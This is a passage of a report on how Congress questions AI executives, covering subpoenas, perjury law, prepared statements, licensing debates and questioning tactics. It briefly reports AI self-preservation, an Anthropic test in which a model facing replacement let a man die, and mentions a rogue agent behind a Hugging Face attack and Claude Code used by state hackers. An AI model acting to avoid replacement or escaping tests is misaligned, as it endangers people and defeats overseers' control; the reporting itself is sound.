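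Altman returned to Washington on 29 July, eight days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face incident. He had come to talk about OpenAI's upcoming models, and he met Senators Raphael Warnock and Bernie Moreno. He told reporters that he had discussed the hack "a little bit" with senators, but that it was not the focus, according to Rozen (2026), in *OpenAI’s Sam Altman discusses rogue agent and new AI models*. That remark is nearly all the public knows about what he told them. The Next Web's *Sam Altman and Jensen Huang to meet Senate Intelligence’s top Democrat* reports that he and Huang were also due to see Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, that week, and that Warner's spokesperson would not disclose the agenda.

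Although also private, these meetings differed from the classified briefings of April 2026, which covered a defined technical subject. Here, executives discussed policy with a few legislators at a time, and Amodei met with only one party. The executives also wanted something from Congress. Amodei has argued for tighter export controls, and Altman had urged Congress to fund AI testing instead of requiring government approval for new models.

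There is a good case for some private contact. An executive who describes an unrepaired security flaw in a public hearing is also describing it to attackers, and one who reveals an unreleased product is informing competitors. In private, a senator who doesn't yet understand how a model escapes from a test can ask basic questions, and an executive can admit to not knowing something without the press reporting it.

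But the meetings left no record that anyone could quote. If Altman gave Moreno one account of the break-in and Warnock another, neither senator would necessarily find out. Altman was not under oath, and the law against unsworn lies probably doesn't cover a conversation with one senator.

A committee can take testimony in secret and still have a record of it if it holds a closed hearing, swears in the witness and keeps a classified transcript. After a less formal meeting, a senator's office can write to the company with its understanding of what the executive said and ask for corrections. A later committee can use the company's confirmation, its corrections or its failure to reply.

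### Who can issue a subpoena

Only committees can issue subpoenas. Individual members can't, nor can ranking members acting without the chair, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's guide for companies, *The Midterm Elections Are Coming* (2026). Most House committees let the chair issue a subpoena alone, while Senate chairs more often need the ranking member's agreement or a vote. The committee doesn't have to accuse the company of anything, as long as the inquiry has a valid legislative purpose.

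This is why Greg Casar and 18 other House Democrats wrote to Johnson on 10 August. In the letter, which Casar's office published, they asked him to schedule open hearings at which the chief executives of the largest AI companies would answer questions under oath. Johnson could not have subpoenaed anyone, as Gizmodo's *House Democrats Want Tech CEOs to Testify Under Oath* notes, but he could have pressed the Republican chairs who could. In June he had said he preferred a "light touch" framework. No House committee appears to have held such a hearing by early December.

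The minority can occasionally win a subpoena by forcing a vote. In July 2025, a House subcommittee voted to subpoena the Justice Department's files on Jeffrey Epstein after three Republicans backed a motion by Summer Lee, a Democrat who later signed the letter to Johnson. Nobody seems to have found enough Republican votes to subpoena an AI company this way.

Hawley was closer to having the power to subpoena than Casar, though as a subcommittee chair he would probably have needed other senators' cooperation. Stanciuc described him as having "subpoena-adjacent machinery". Hawley does not appear to have tried to subpoena Altman. A subpoena might have worked, because chief executives usually appear when a committee insists. In late 2023, the Senate Judiciary Committee subpoenaed the heads of Discord, Snap and X for a hearing on child safety after they declined to come. All three testified in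 January 2024.

### Jim Jordan's subpoena for OpenAI's documents

Congress did subpoena OpenAI in 2025, but over other countries' speech rules. On 5 November, Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, demanded information about the company's dealings with foreign governments. He feared that regulators in the European Union, the United Kingdom and Brazil would restrict what Americans could say on AI platforms, because companies tend to apply one policy worldwide, according to Bloomberg's *Key House Republican Presses OpenAI’s CEO Over Foreign Rules* (2025).

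Documents suited Jordan's purpose better than testimony. An executive asked about two years of contacts with regulators would honestly forget most of them, while the emails would show who asked for what and how the company replied. Documents are also better than testimony on safety, but Hawley asked for OpenAI's internal communications by letter, so the company could withhold any of them without being in contempt.

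Even after a committee issues a subpoena, company lawyers usually negotiate over which documents to produce and when, and Congress has no judge on hand to rule that a demand is too broad. Companies also worry because a committee can publish the documents it receives. For an AI developer, those could include security details and plans for unreleased models, so agreeing on how to handle them may get the committee the documents sooner.

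### What happens if an executive ignores a subpoena

A witness who ignores a congressional subpoena, or who appears under one but refuses to answer a pertinent question, commits a misdemeanour punishable by one to twelve months in jail. Before the witness can be prosecuted, the full House or Senate must vote for contempt and refer the case to the US attorney in Washington. The Justice Department then decides whether to prosecute. Arnold & Porter notes that only a handful of people have been held in contempt in recent years and that the department has sometimes declined to act.

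Defying a subpoena can lead to prison, though. Steve Bannon and Peter Navarro, two former advisers to President Trump, each served four months in 2024 for defying House subpoenas. The recent case closest to Altman's position is that of Ralph de la Torre, who ran the hospital company Steward Health Care. He ignored a Senate subpoena to testify, and in September 2024 the Senate unanimously held him in criminal contempt. He resigned within days, but he does not appear to have been prosecuted for contempt.

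The House or Senate can instead sue for a court order requiring the executive to comply. In 2016 the Senate voted 96 to 0 to sue Carl Ferrer, chief executive of the classified-advertising site Backpage, over documents he had withheld. About ten months after the subpoena, a judge ordered him to produce them. An AI developer might release several models in that time.

In theory, Congress could also have a defiant witness arrested without involving a court or a prosecutor. The Congressional Research Service's *Congress’s Contempt Power and the Enforcement of Congressional Subpoenas* calls this inherent contempt and says Congress still has this power, subject to practical limits. Neither chamber has detained anyone this way since the 1930s, so the threat is unlikely to worry a chief executive.

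### What a false answer risks

A witness commits perjury under section 1621 of the federal criminal code by wilfully saying something under oath that they don't believe to be true. The statement must be material, meaning it could influence the committee's work. The maximum sentence is five years.

A misleading answer is not necessarily perjury. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), a lawyer for creditors had asked the film producer Samuel Bronston whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. Bronston answered that his company had had one for about six months, which was true, but he had also had a personal account. The Supreme Court held that this was not perjury, because it was the questioner's job to notice the evasion and press for a direct answer. Senators with five minutes for questions often don't do this.

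Lying without an oath can also be a crime. Section 1001 applies to anyone who knowingly makes a materially false statement to the federal government, or conceals a material fact by a "trick, scheme, or device". The maximum sentence is also five years in prison. For Congress, the section covers only administrative matters, such as claims for payment, and investigations or reviews under the authority of "any committee, subcommittee, commission or office of the Congress".

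The U.S. Department of Justice's *1996 Amendments to 18 U.S.C. § 1001* gives the reason for this limit. After a 1995 Supreme Court decision, several courts concluded that section 1001 no longer covered lies to Congress. Congress restored the protection in 1996 but limited it so that people could write freely to their representatives. Without the limit, a constituent who exaggerated in an angry letter might have committed a felony.

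Section 1505, as published on GovInfo, makes it a crime to corruptly obstruct a committee's inquiry, also punishable by up to five years in prison. A related section defines "corruptly" to include making misleading statements or withholding information for an improper purpose, so some evasions can be crimes even if they are not perjury.

The consequences of a deliberate, material lie therefore depend on where the executive tells it.

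| Where the lie appears | Perjury? | False statement? | Obstruction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply to minority members, such as Casar | No, there is no oath | Probably not, since no committee is investigating | Probably not, for the same reason |
| Reply to a subcommittee chair who has opened an investigation, such as Hawley | Only if the company swears to the reply | Yes | Yes, if the purpose is improper |
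| Unsworn hearing | No | Yes in an investigation; arguable if the hearing is about a bill | Yes, if it is part of an inquiry and the purpose is improper |
| Sworn hearing | Yes | As for an unsworn hearing | As for an unsworn hearing |

A false statement in a letter to Hawley could be a felony, while the same statement in a letter to Casar might not be a crime under these statutes. A prosecutor might argue that a member's office is an "office of the Congress", but the argument would be weak. Blumenthal (2026), who wrote to Altman in the same week as Hawley, is also in the minority, so his questions probably carried less legal weight than Hawley's. OpenAI's August reply failed to mention employees' warnings, but that was an omission, and nobody has shown that the reply contained a lie.

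An executive who misleads a congressional subcommittee can be prosecuted for obstruction, just as if they had misled a full committee. During the 2010 Gulf of Mexico oil spill, a House subcommittee asked BP how much oil was leaking, and prosecutors later accused David Rainey, a BP vice president, of obstructing its inquiry. Rainey argued that the obstruction statute, section 1505, mentions committees but not subcommittees, and the trial court agreed. The appeals court rejected the argument in 2014 in *United States of America v. David Rainey*, an opinion by Higginson. But the trial judge threw out the obstruction charge the following year, and a jury acquitted Rainey of a separate charge of lying to investigators.

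An oath therefore adds less legal risk than most people assume. If a committee is investigating, an unsworn lie already carries the same maximum sentence as perjury, and it can be easier to prosecute. Courts traditionally require two witnesses, or one witness and independent corroboration, for perjury under section 1621, but not for false statements under section 1001. The oath matters more at a hearing about a bill, where a defence lawyer could argue that the committee wasn't investigating anything.

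### Which AI witnesses took an oath

Altman swore to tell the truth before the Senate Judiciary subcommittee in May 2023, and Amodei did so before the same panel that July. Huang was also under oath for his closed House interview on 1 December 2026.

In other cases, whether witnesses are sworn in depends on the committee's usual practice. The House and Senate homeland security committees customarily swear in their witnesses, so Graham in December 2025 and the panel at Hawley's hearing probably testified under oath. The Senate Commerce Committee usually doesn't, and Altman does not appear to have taken an oath there in May 2025. The start of the hearing transcript shows whether witnesses took an oath, because the chair administers it before the first witness speaks.

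An oath can also make a witness less informative. Huang repeatedly answered "I do not recall" in his sworn interview. He may have forgotten, but lawyers advise sworn witnesses not to guess, and it is very hard to prove that someone remembers something. Committees can reduce the problem by sending witnesses the relevant documents in advance, so they have less excuse for forgetting.

### The tobacco executives and the odds of prosecution

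On 14 April 1994, the chief executives of seven American tobacco companies took an oath before a House subcommittee. A member, Ron Wyden, asked each whether nicotine was addictive, and each said he believed it was not. Within weeks, newspapers quoted leaked papers from one of the companies, Brown & Williamson, whose general counsel had written in 1963 that nicotine was addictive.

Representative Marty Meehan asked the Justice Department that December to investigate the executives for perjury. The department's criminal inquiry into the industry lasted about five years and ended without charges against any of the executives. They had been careful to testify about what they believed, so to convict them, prosecutors would have had to prove that each man privately thought nicotine was addictive. They couldn't prove that with a 1963 memo written by someone else.

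The testimony still hurt the industry. The pictures of seven men with their right hands raised became a symbol of corporate dishonesty. In 1999 the government brought a civil racketeering case, and in 2006 a federal judge ruled that tobacco companies had deceived the public for decades about the effects of smoking, including addiction. The companies' documents mattered much more in that case than anything the executives had told Congress.

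AI executives have even more room to testify about beliefs, since they are often asked to predict what a future model will do. Huang's statement that Nvidia had not sold to customers "it believed" were diverting chips is protected in the same way as the tobacco executives' answers. A member who wants the oath to matter should ask whether a specific event happened, such as whether the witness saw a particular warning before a particular date.

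Prosecutions for lying to Congress are rare in any industry. P.J. Meitl, a lawyer who counted the cases for a 2007 law review article, found only six convictions since the 1940s. There have been a few more since the article was published. Donald Trump's former lawyer Michael Cohen pleaded guilty in 2018 to making false statements to Congress in a letter to two committees about a planned tower in Moscow. His case shows that executives can be prosecuted for false written answers as well as false testimony.

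A company about to sell shares to the public probably worries less about prosecution than about bad publicity. If a journalist exposes a false answer six months later, the chief executive can be hurt even without a prosecution. This pressure doesn't require an oath or a subpoena, but the answer must be published and someone must be able to check it.

### Subpoenas after 3 January 2027

Democrats take control of both chambers and their committees on 3 January 2027. Most of the ranking members who could only write letters in 2026 will be in line to become chairs. In the House, many of them will be able to issue subpoenas without anyone else's approval.

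Before the election, the law firm Arnold & Porter predicted that a Democratic House would seek information from companies because the Trump administration would resist providing it. *Where Do We Go From Here*, by the law firm King & Spalding, makes the same prediction. Nvidia looks likely to be among the first companies asked. Hendrix and Jackson quote Hakeem Jeffries, the incoming Speaker, promising a "swift, thorough and wide-ranging investigation" of the company and the Commerce Department. Senator Andy Kim wants Huang, the commerce secretary and the treasury secretary to testify under oath.

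The new chairs will have trouble enforcing subpoenas. Arnold & Porter warns that Trump's Justice Department may be less likely to prosecute someone for contempt at a Democratic chair's request. Democrats sued several times to enforce subpoenas after winning the House in 2018 and could do so again, but a company with good lawyers can make a lawsuit last for much of a two-year Congress.

House subpoenas expire with the Congress that issued them, so Jordan's demand to OpenAI will end unless the new chair renews it. Hawley will lose control of his subcommittee, and his investigation of OpenAI will continue only if his Democratic successor wants it to. That successor could be Kim, the subcommittee's ranking member, who attended the September hearing.

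A Democratic chair could also send OpenAI a letter, as part of a committee investigation, about the nine matters that Casar says the company left unanswered. OpenAI could still decline to answer, but the chair could then issue a subpoena, and a deliberate lie in any reply would be a crime.

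## What executives disclose and ask for in their prepared statements

The written statements that AI companies filed between 2023 and 2025 contained very little new information about risk. They mostly described the benefits of AI and asked for policies. Yet a written statement should be the best account of AI risk that a committee gets from a company, because staff and lawyers have time to check every line before the hearing.

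### Four kinds of sentence

The most important parts of a prepared statement are its forecasts, promises, policy requests and factual claims about the company's own systems, and each needs a different kind of check.

- A fact is something the company has built, measured or seen. Altman (2023), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, wrote that GPT-4 refused more than 99% of requests for content that OpenAI's policies disallow. Outsiders can test that, although the result depends on how cunningly they word the requests.
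- A forecast is about what AI will do later. In his May 2025 statement to the Senate Commerce Committee, Altman was confident that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive during President Trump's time in office, which means by January 2029. He also called AGI "a weakly defined term", so people may still disagree in 2029 about whether he was right.
- A promise is about what the company will do. Altman wrote in 2023 that OpenAI would be "increasingly cautious" with more capable models. He gave no date and named no act, so nobody could show that the company had broken its word.
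- A request for policy can't be true or false, but a reader can ask who would gain from it. Brad Smith of Microsoft asked the government in May 2025 to drop limits on how many AI chips companies could ship to countries such as Poland, India and Saudi Arabia. Microsoft was building AI infrastructure in more than 40 countries.

Some statements are hard to classify as fact or opinion. Altman wrote in 2025 that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it", meaning that every tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount of intelligence. Intelligence has no agreed unit, although the claim sounds like a measurement. Taken alone, the claim is also an argument against spending more, since each equal gain costs ten times as much as the last. Altman avoided that conclusion by adding that OpenAI believes the value of steady gains in intelligence is "super-exponential".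 His case for more investment depends on that opinion.

Statements also contain a lot of material that fits none of these categories. Altman told senators in 2023 about a pool installer with dyslexia who used an AI tool to write emails and credited it with helping him win a $260,000 contract. The story doesn't help a senator who wants to know what could go wrong.

### How much was new

The table gives a rough estimate of how much each statement added to what the public already knew about the risks of AI.

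| Statement | Main subjects | New facts about risk |
|---|---|---|
| Altman, May 2023 | OpenAI's products and safety practices; licensing | Almost none |
| Amodei, July 2023 | Dangers expected within three years; compulsory testing | About a tenth of the text |
| Altman, May 2025 | Benefits of AI; infrastructure | None |
| Smith, May 2025 | Electricity, training for workers, exports | None |
| Clark, June 2025 | Competition with China; government testing | Little |
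| Chhabra, December 2025 | Export controls on chips and chip-making tools | None that Anthropic had not already published |

Altman's 2023 statement has the most detail about safety, but he took most of it from documents that OpenAI had already released. Eight of its 50 references cite the GPT-4 system card, a safety report published that March. The summary is useful to a senator who hasn't read the original, but it leaves out an important result. Altman wrote that the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, had tested GPT-4's ability to carry out certain actions on its own. He didn't mention the system card's finding that GPT-4 had been ineffective at copying itself and acquiring resources in early tests.

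By May 2025, Altman had cut his discussion of risk to three sentences in a written statement of roughly a thousand words. He wrote that AGI had to be safe, that it would create new risks and that OpenAI tested its models relentlessly, but he didn't say what the tests had found. Senators didn't hear those sentences, because he put aside his script and talked about learning to program in his attic in St. Louis.

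The committee was partly responsible, since it had called the hearing "Winning the AI Race", a title that would naturally lead companies to write about data centres. Smith's statement was much longer than Altman's and contained many facts, including an estimate that the country would need half a million new electricians over the next decade. The danger he discussed at most length was that China might get American chips or sell its own technology to the rest of the world first.

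Jack Clark of Anthropic testified the following month to the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. He argued for tighter chip controls and more government testing of models, and predicted that very powerful AI could be built by late 2026 or early 2027. A forecast that specific is useful to a committee because it can recall the witness on that date to review the prediction.

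Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, did describe a real attack, which had led the House Homeland Security Committee to ask Amodei to testify. Chhabra (2025), in *Statement for the Record*, told a Senate Foreign Relations subcommittee that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used the company's Claude Code tool against about 30 organisations, and that the AI had carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work by itself. A statement should contain facts like these, but Anthropic had already published them on 13 November, 19 days before the hearing. They took up about one of the statement's 13 pages, and most of the rest was about keeping advanced chips and chip-making equipment out of China.

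### Amodei's warning about biological weapons

Dario Amodei's statement of July 2023 is the fullest early disclosure of risk by an AI executive. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) told senators that Anthropic had spent six months working with biosecurity experts to find out whether language models could help someone misuse biology. Some steps in causing such harm require specialised knowledge that people can't find on Google or in textbooks, and the researchers wanted to know whether an AI system could supply it.

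They found that the models of the time could fill in some of the difficult steps, but "incompletely and unreliably". Amodei called this "the first, nascent signs of risk". He forecast that, without proper safeguards, there would be a substantial risk in two to three years of AI systems filling in "all the missing pieces", which would give many more people the technical ability to carry out a large-scale biological attack. He added that Anthropic had already trained its public model to be less likely to answer dangerous requests and had built systems to detect people who made them.

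Amodei based the forecast on how fast AI was improving. He wrote that the number of chips used to train a model was growing by a factor of two to five each year, that chip speed was doubling every one to two years and that algorithms were becoming about twice as efficient each year. Multiplying these rates gives combined growth of about 6 to 20 times a year, or between 32 times over two years and 8,000 times over three. That was a good reason to expect much better models, but it wasn't enough to predict which biological skills they would have, or when.

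Amodei described the findings only "at a very coarse level of detail" and offered any interested senator a private briefing. His statement doesn't identify the steps, the experts or the models, or give any scores. In a blog post the next day, Anthropic added that the experts had spent more than 150 hours on the work. Amodei had good reason to keep the steps secret, because a list of what a model gets right about biological weapons is partly a set of instructions. But he could have said how many steps the experts tested and how many the model got right. Without those numbers, senators could not judge how close the danger was, and nobody could repeat the test a year later and compare the results.

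The forecast period ran from July 2025 to July 2026, and the evidence is mixed. In May 2025, Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would give serious help to people with basic technical training. By September 2026, in *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5*, the company was treating that model as having reached its threshold for help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. In November it judged that a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not reached the higher threshold, for novel weapons. The lower threshold is closer to what Amodei had predicted, so by his own company's assessment he was roughly right. But these are a developer's cautious judgments, and they don't prove that anyone could build a weapon.

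A randomised trial with 153 novices in a laboratory gives his forecast less support. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) found that help from AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of tasks. The trial used models from the start of Amodei's forecast period, and developers have released much stronger ones since. It also tested whether people could do the laboratory work, while Amodei had written about missing knowledge. He was probably right that models would acquire much of that knowledge, but there is still little public evidence about how far an untrained person could get with it.

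Amodei also proposed requiring new models to pass safety tests during development and before release, which could cost his company money. He suggested that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal measurement agency, oversee the testing. He warned that strict standards could slow AI development substantially, and wrote that "this may be a necessary outcome".

### Altman on government approval, 2023 to 2026

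Altman asked for something similar in May 2023 and has since lobbied against such measures, though the proposals he opposed were not identical to the ones he had supported.

In his written statement, he suggested that the government consider "licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing models above a certain level of capability. Registration would require a company to tell the government that a model exists, but only licensing would let the government refuse permission.

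The official record, the Senate Committee on the Judiciary's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), shows that Altman chose the stronger option, licensing, when he answered questions. Senator Lindsey Graham asked, "Do you agree, Mr. Altman, that these tools you're creating should be licensed?" He replied, "Yes. We've been calling for this." Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses what they would do if they were "queen or king for a day". Altman first proposed an agency to license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", with the power to revoke licences. He also wanted independent audits and tests that models must pass before release, including one for whether a model could copy itself and escape.

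Altman told Senator Mazie Hirono that the licence was meant for the approach to AGI, "not for what these models are capable of today." When Senator Jon Ossoff pressed him to define the threshold, he said the easiest measure was the computing power used in training. But he said he would prefer to list dangerous abilities, such as manipulating people's beliefs or helping to create new biological agents.

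Two years later, Senator Ted Cruz asked how harmful it would be for America to follow the European Union and create "a heavy handed prior approval government regulatory process for AI". "I think that would be disastrous," Altman replied. He then discussed restrictions on training data, chip manufacturing and infrastructure, and said he was nervous about the government setting standards too early.

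Cruz's question was broader than Altman's 2023 proposal because he mentioned no threshold, and few witnesses would defend a process that the chairman had already called heavy-handed. Altman could have rejected that process and still wanted licences for a handful of very powerful models, but he didn't say so, even when Senator Brian Schatz asked whether self-regulation was enough. "No. I think some policy is good," Altman said. He added that, as he learned more about how the world works, he had become "more afraid that it could go too far".

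That is the clearest explanation he has given Congress, but it is rather thin because he didn't say what he had learned. He already knew about the main danger in 2023, when he warned Senator Peter Welch that an agency could slow American companies so much that China would overtake them, but he thought then that the risk was worth taking.

In June 2026, Altman went to Washington to argue against requiring developers to get government approval before releasing new models, according to a company statement reported in Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman to urge US lawmakers not to require AI model approvals* (2026). OpenAI wanted Congress to give the Commerce Department more money for testing and for hiring scientists who understood cybersecurity, biological weapons and national security. The Next Web's *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* describes this as asking for the capacity to evaluate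 models without the authority to block them. President Trump had just signed an order asking companies to voluntarily let the government test their models for up to 30 days before full release.

This time Altman did contradict his 2023 position. He was opposing several proposals at once, so the threshold might still have been different, but he had wanted an agency that could refuse licences and now he didn't. His forecasts make the change harder to explain. In 2023 he wanted licences because AGI might be coming, though he thought it could take a long time. By 2025 he expected it within four years. If licences were a sensible precaution when AGI seemed distant, they should have seemed more sensible as it came closer.

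OpenAI has supported some regulation. In July 2026, Altman told reporters that he supported federal AI legislation, according to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman Voices Support for Federal AI Guardrails During DC Visit* (2026). In September the company asked Congress for compulsory national rules. That month Altman also called the government's voluntary review of the forthcoming Astra model a "productive process", according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). Astra was the first model that OpenAI had rated "critical" for hacking ability. Since OpenAI was pleased with a voluntary review of such a dangerous model, it should have to explain any objection to a compulsory one.

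The government has been able to hold back models without a licensing law. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department invoked a rarely used power to make Anthropic suspend all access to its Fable 5 model, according to Senator Mark Warner's office (2026). Later that month, the administration asked OpenAI to limit its next release. In a memo to employees, Altman called this "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Warner and other senators complained about the process and the lack of transparency around the administration's actions. A licensing agency would be slower and more bureaucratic, but it would normally have to publish its standards, and companies could appeal its decisions.

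### Amodei's proposals of November 2026

Amodei has kept asking for compulsory tests and has added stronger measures. He called for a slowdown in September 2026, and Altman backed him. In his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he outlined a law requiring the leading AI developers to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and let evaluators work inside their offices. The government could block training it considered too risky. Developers would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, but Amodei doesn't want a general pause.

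These proposals would cover more than approval before release. A government office that checked only finished products would not have seen the internal research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. The licences Altman asked for in his 2023 statement could have covered such a model, since they were for development as well as release, but the approval rules he opposed in June 2026 would not have.

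Amodei made his proposals in an essay, so no legislator could ask him what he meant. Someone has to decide which models count as "much stronger", and what evidence would justify stopping a training run that has already cost a lot of money. It's also unclear what would happen during the 60 to 90 days, and why that would be long enough. In 2023, Ossoff got Altman to give examples of a licensing threshold within a few minutes. A committee could question Amodei in the same way, which would put his answers on the public record.

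Anthropic's record is less consistent than a comparison of 2023 with 2026 suggests. In 2024, California legislators considered SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safety plans. Anthropic asked them to drop a proposed oversight agency and to limit the state's power to act before any harm had occurred. After they amended the bill, Anthropic said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI opposed it, arguing that such rules should come from Congress. The governor vetoed the bill.

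### Are companies writing their own rules?

Many critics believe that AI companies use testimony to get rules that suit them. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry gains control over its regulators. This worry came up as soon as Altman asked for an agency. Gary Marcus, the researcher who testified beside him, supported the idea but warned that regulation could create "so much burden that only the big players can do it". Senator Josh Hawley said that agencies "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate" and suggested letting people sue AI companies instead.

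Companies can capture the agency that regulates them without anyone lying. Senators who don't understand a new technology ask the people who build it which rules would work. The companies suggest tests they already run and thresholds they can accept, and later supply many of the experts who staff the agency. The 2023 transcript shows something like the start of this process. Kennedy asked Altman to send him details of the safety tests, and Altman agreed. Kennedy then asked whether there were people qualified to administer the rules, and Altman offered to send recommendations.

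Each company's requests also suited its business. IBM, which sells AI tools to other companies and has no consumer chatbot, wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI and saw no need for a new agency. Microsoft wanted fewer limits on exports for its foreign data centres. Chhabra told senators that Anthropic had stopped serving companies majority-owned by Chinese firms, at a cost to its near-term profits, and asked them to consider restricting such access across the industry. Such a restriction may well be good for national security, but it would also prevent Anthropic's competitors from taking the customers it had turned away.

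The critics' best evidence is what companies did outside the hearings. In June 2023, a month after Altman told senators that regulation was essential, *Time* reported that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to keep general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 out of the AI Act's strictest category. According to *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue* (Stan, 2026), by September 2026 OpenAI's president was helping to fund a super PAC (a campaign group that can spend unlimited sums) that wanted federal law to override state AI laws. Together with SB 1047 and the June 2026 visit, this suggests that OpenAI favours strict rules until they might pass, then opposes them.

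Defenders of the companies reply that executives asked for rules that would bind their own firms. Altman told Welch that "the regulatory pressure should be on us" and on Google, and that startups, independent researchers and open-source developers should have room to work. His request to exempt small developers suggests that he was not trying to keep them out of the market, but a startup would lose the exemption as soon as its models became good enough to threaten OpenAI's. Amodei's testimony supports the defenders more strongly, because he told senators that the tests he wanted might slow the whole industry down, and a purely self-interested executive would be unlikely to volunteer that.

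Defenders can also point out that the politics changed. In 2023, senators of both parties had already raised the idea of an agency and were enthusiastic about it, so a witness who proposed one was agreeing with them. By May 2025, Cruz chaired the committee and was mocking companies that had "foolishly" supported regulation. Even Schatz, a Democrat, said that nobody on his side was proposing European-style approval. Microsoft, which had proposed licences for the most capable models in 2023, shifted in the same direction as OpenAI, and Smith told Cruz that preapproval requirements would slow innovation. An executive might reasonably have decided that licensing had no chance and that asking for it would only annoy the chairman.

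This explains why Altman stopped asking for a licence, but not why he called prior approval disastrous or travelled to Washington a year later to argue against it. By then compulsory approval was under serious consideration again, so he could have supported it without looking naive. Politics have since become tougher for AI companies. Two days before the midterm elections, *Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) was already describing how OpenAI planned to deal with a harsher Washington.

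The charge of capture is also too easy to make. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to *AI leaders beg*, an Axios report from December 2026. Critics have also accused companies of capture for opposing strict rules. If supporting a law and opposing it both count as proof, the accusation doesn't help us judge whether the law is any good. Amodei's plan could help Anthropic and still reduce the risk of a catastrophe.

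Legislators will learn more from a company's position on a particular bill than from its support for regulation in general. Before a hearing, a committee can ask each company which pending bills it supports, which clauses it has asked members to change and which campaign groups it or its leaders have funded. If an executive's written statement then asks for strong safety rules, members can compare it with the company's lobbying.

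## Asking questions whose answers can be checked

A member of Congress can usually establish one or two facts in five minutes, so it helps to choose them beforehand. The best questions are short and ask for one thing, preferably something the witness's company has already measured or written down. The most important question should come first. At the House hearing on AI and China in June 2025, Representative Jill Tokuda asked two other questions before she asked about superintelligence, and left too little time for an answer, according to the blogger thezvi in *Congress Asks Better Questions*. Members also need time for a follow-up question, because witnesses often answer the first one vaguely.

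### Six kinds of question

Opinion questions are the easiest for a witness, since nobody can prove an opinion wrong. In May 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal reminded Sam Altman that he had once called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. Blumenthal suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs, which Blumenthal called his own "biggest nightmare", and asked what Altman's was. *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023) shows that Altman took the hint and talked about jobs. Gary Marcus, the researcher beside him, pointed out that Altman "never told us what his worst fear actually is". Blumenthal let Altman try again, and Altman said he feared that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", which could mean almost anything.

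A yes-or-no question is harder to evade, but the answer is useful only if the witness has some reason to avoid giving it. Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2025) records that in May 2025 Senator Ed Markey asked Altman whether the federal government should help to measure AI's effect on the environment. Altman said that measuring was usually good and began to explain how AI could help with the climate. Markey cut him off and asked again. "Sure," Altman said, "and I think you should use AI to help." Markey got a yes, but few executives would oppose a study. Yes-or-no questions, like oaths, work better for testimony about specific past events.

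Asking for a number makes an answer easy to check, provided the witness has the number. At the same hearing, Senator Ben Ray Luján asked Brad Smith how many Microsoft engineers worked on reducing the energy use of models and hardware. Smith said he didn't know "off the top of my head" and offered to find out. He then talked about water, which was also part of the question, and said Microsoft had more than 90 water projects across the United States. Earlier he had told another senator that the company had 872 permit applications worldwide. Executives come with the numbers they want to use, so a member who wants a different one should ask for it a week before the hearing.

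A numerical answer can also let readers check a claim made in the question. After the June 2025 hearing, Representative Haley Stevens stated in a question to Jack Clark of Anthropic that American models like Claude "consistently refuse" dangerous requests that a Chinese model, DeepSeek's R1, would answer. Clark replied in *Questions for the Record* (2025) that Anthropic had tested an updated R1 on 24 expert-level questions about biological weapons. R1 had refused four, and two Claude models had refused 13 and 12. Claude refused about three times as often as R1, but only about half the time. Clark didn't point out that this was less than "consistently", and nobody outside Anthropic could have done so without the figures.

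Asking a witness to confirm the company's own research saves time, because the company can't easily dispute it. In the official transcript from the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2025), Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, described to Clark an Anthropic experiment in which an AI called Alex learned that a man called Kyle wanted to replace it. Krishnamoorthi said that Alex had been given the chance to let Kyle die and had taken it, and he asked whether that was correct. Clark said that Anthropic put its models in extreme situations, and that "sometimes they take actions which we then need to study". Krishnamoorthi replied, "So the answer is yes," and Clark said, "Correct."

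Krishnamoorthi's last remark was a follow-up that took about two seconds and made a vague answer more specific, but it dropped Clark's "sometimes", and the committee never learned how often the AI had let Kyle die. Senator Jon Ossoff had used a follow-up better in May 2023. He asked Altman which abilities should mean a model needs a licence, and Altman said he would rather get back to Ossoff's office later than answer "off the cuff". Ossoff asked him to "opine" anyway, since he was "not making law", and Altman named two abilities on the spot.

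Requests for commitments fail when the legislator is too easily satisfied or gives up. In 2023, Senator Marsha Blackburn asked Altman to commit not to train models on artists' copyrighted work without their consent. Altman replied that Jukebox, a music generator she had named, was a research release, not a product. Blackburn mentioned the file-sharing service Napster and what it had cost musicians, but she didn't insist on a yes or no.

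In 2025, Senator John Fetterman asked whether Microsoft could commit that its deal to buy power from the Three Mile Island nuclear plant would not raise electricity bills for families in Pennsylvania. Smith promised that the company would manage its data centres so that its activity "does not raise the price of electricity" for the community. Fetterman thanked him and moved on without asking which bills would be compared, over what period, or by whom.

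### Neal Dunn asks about blackmail

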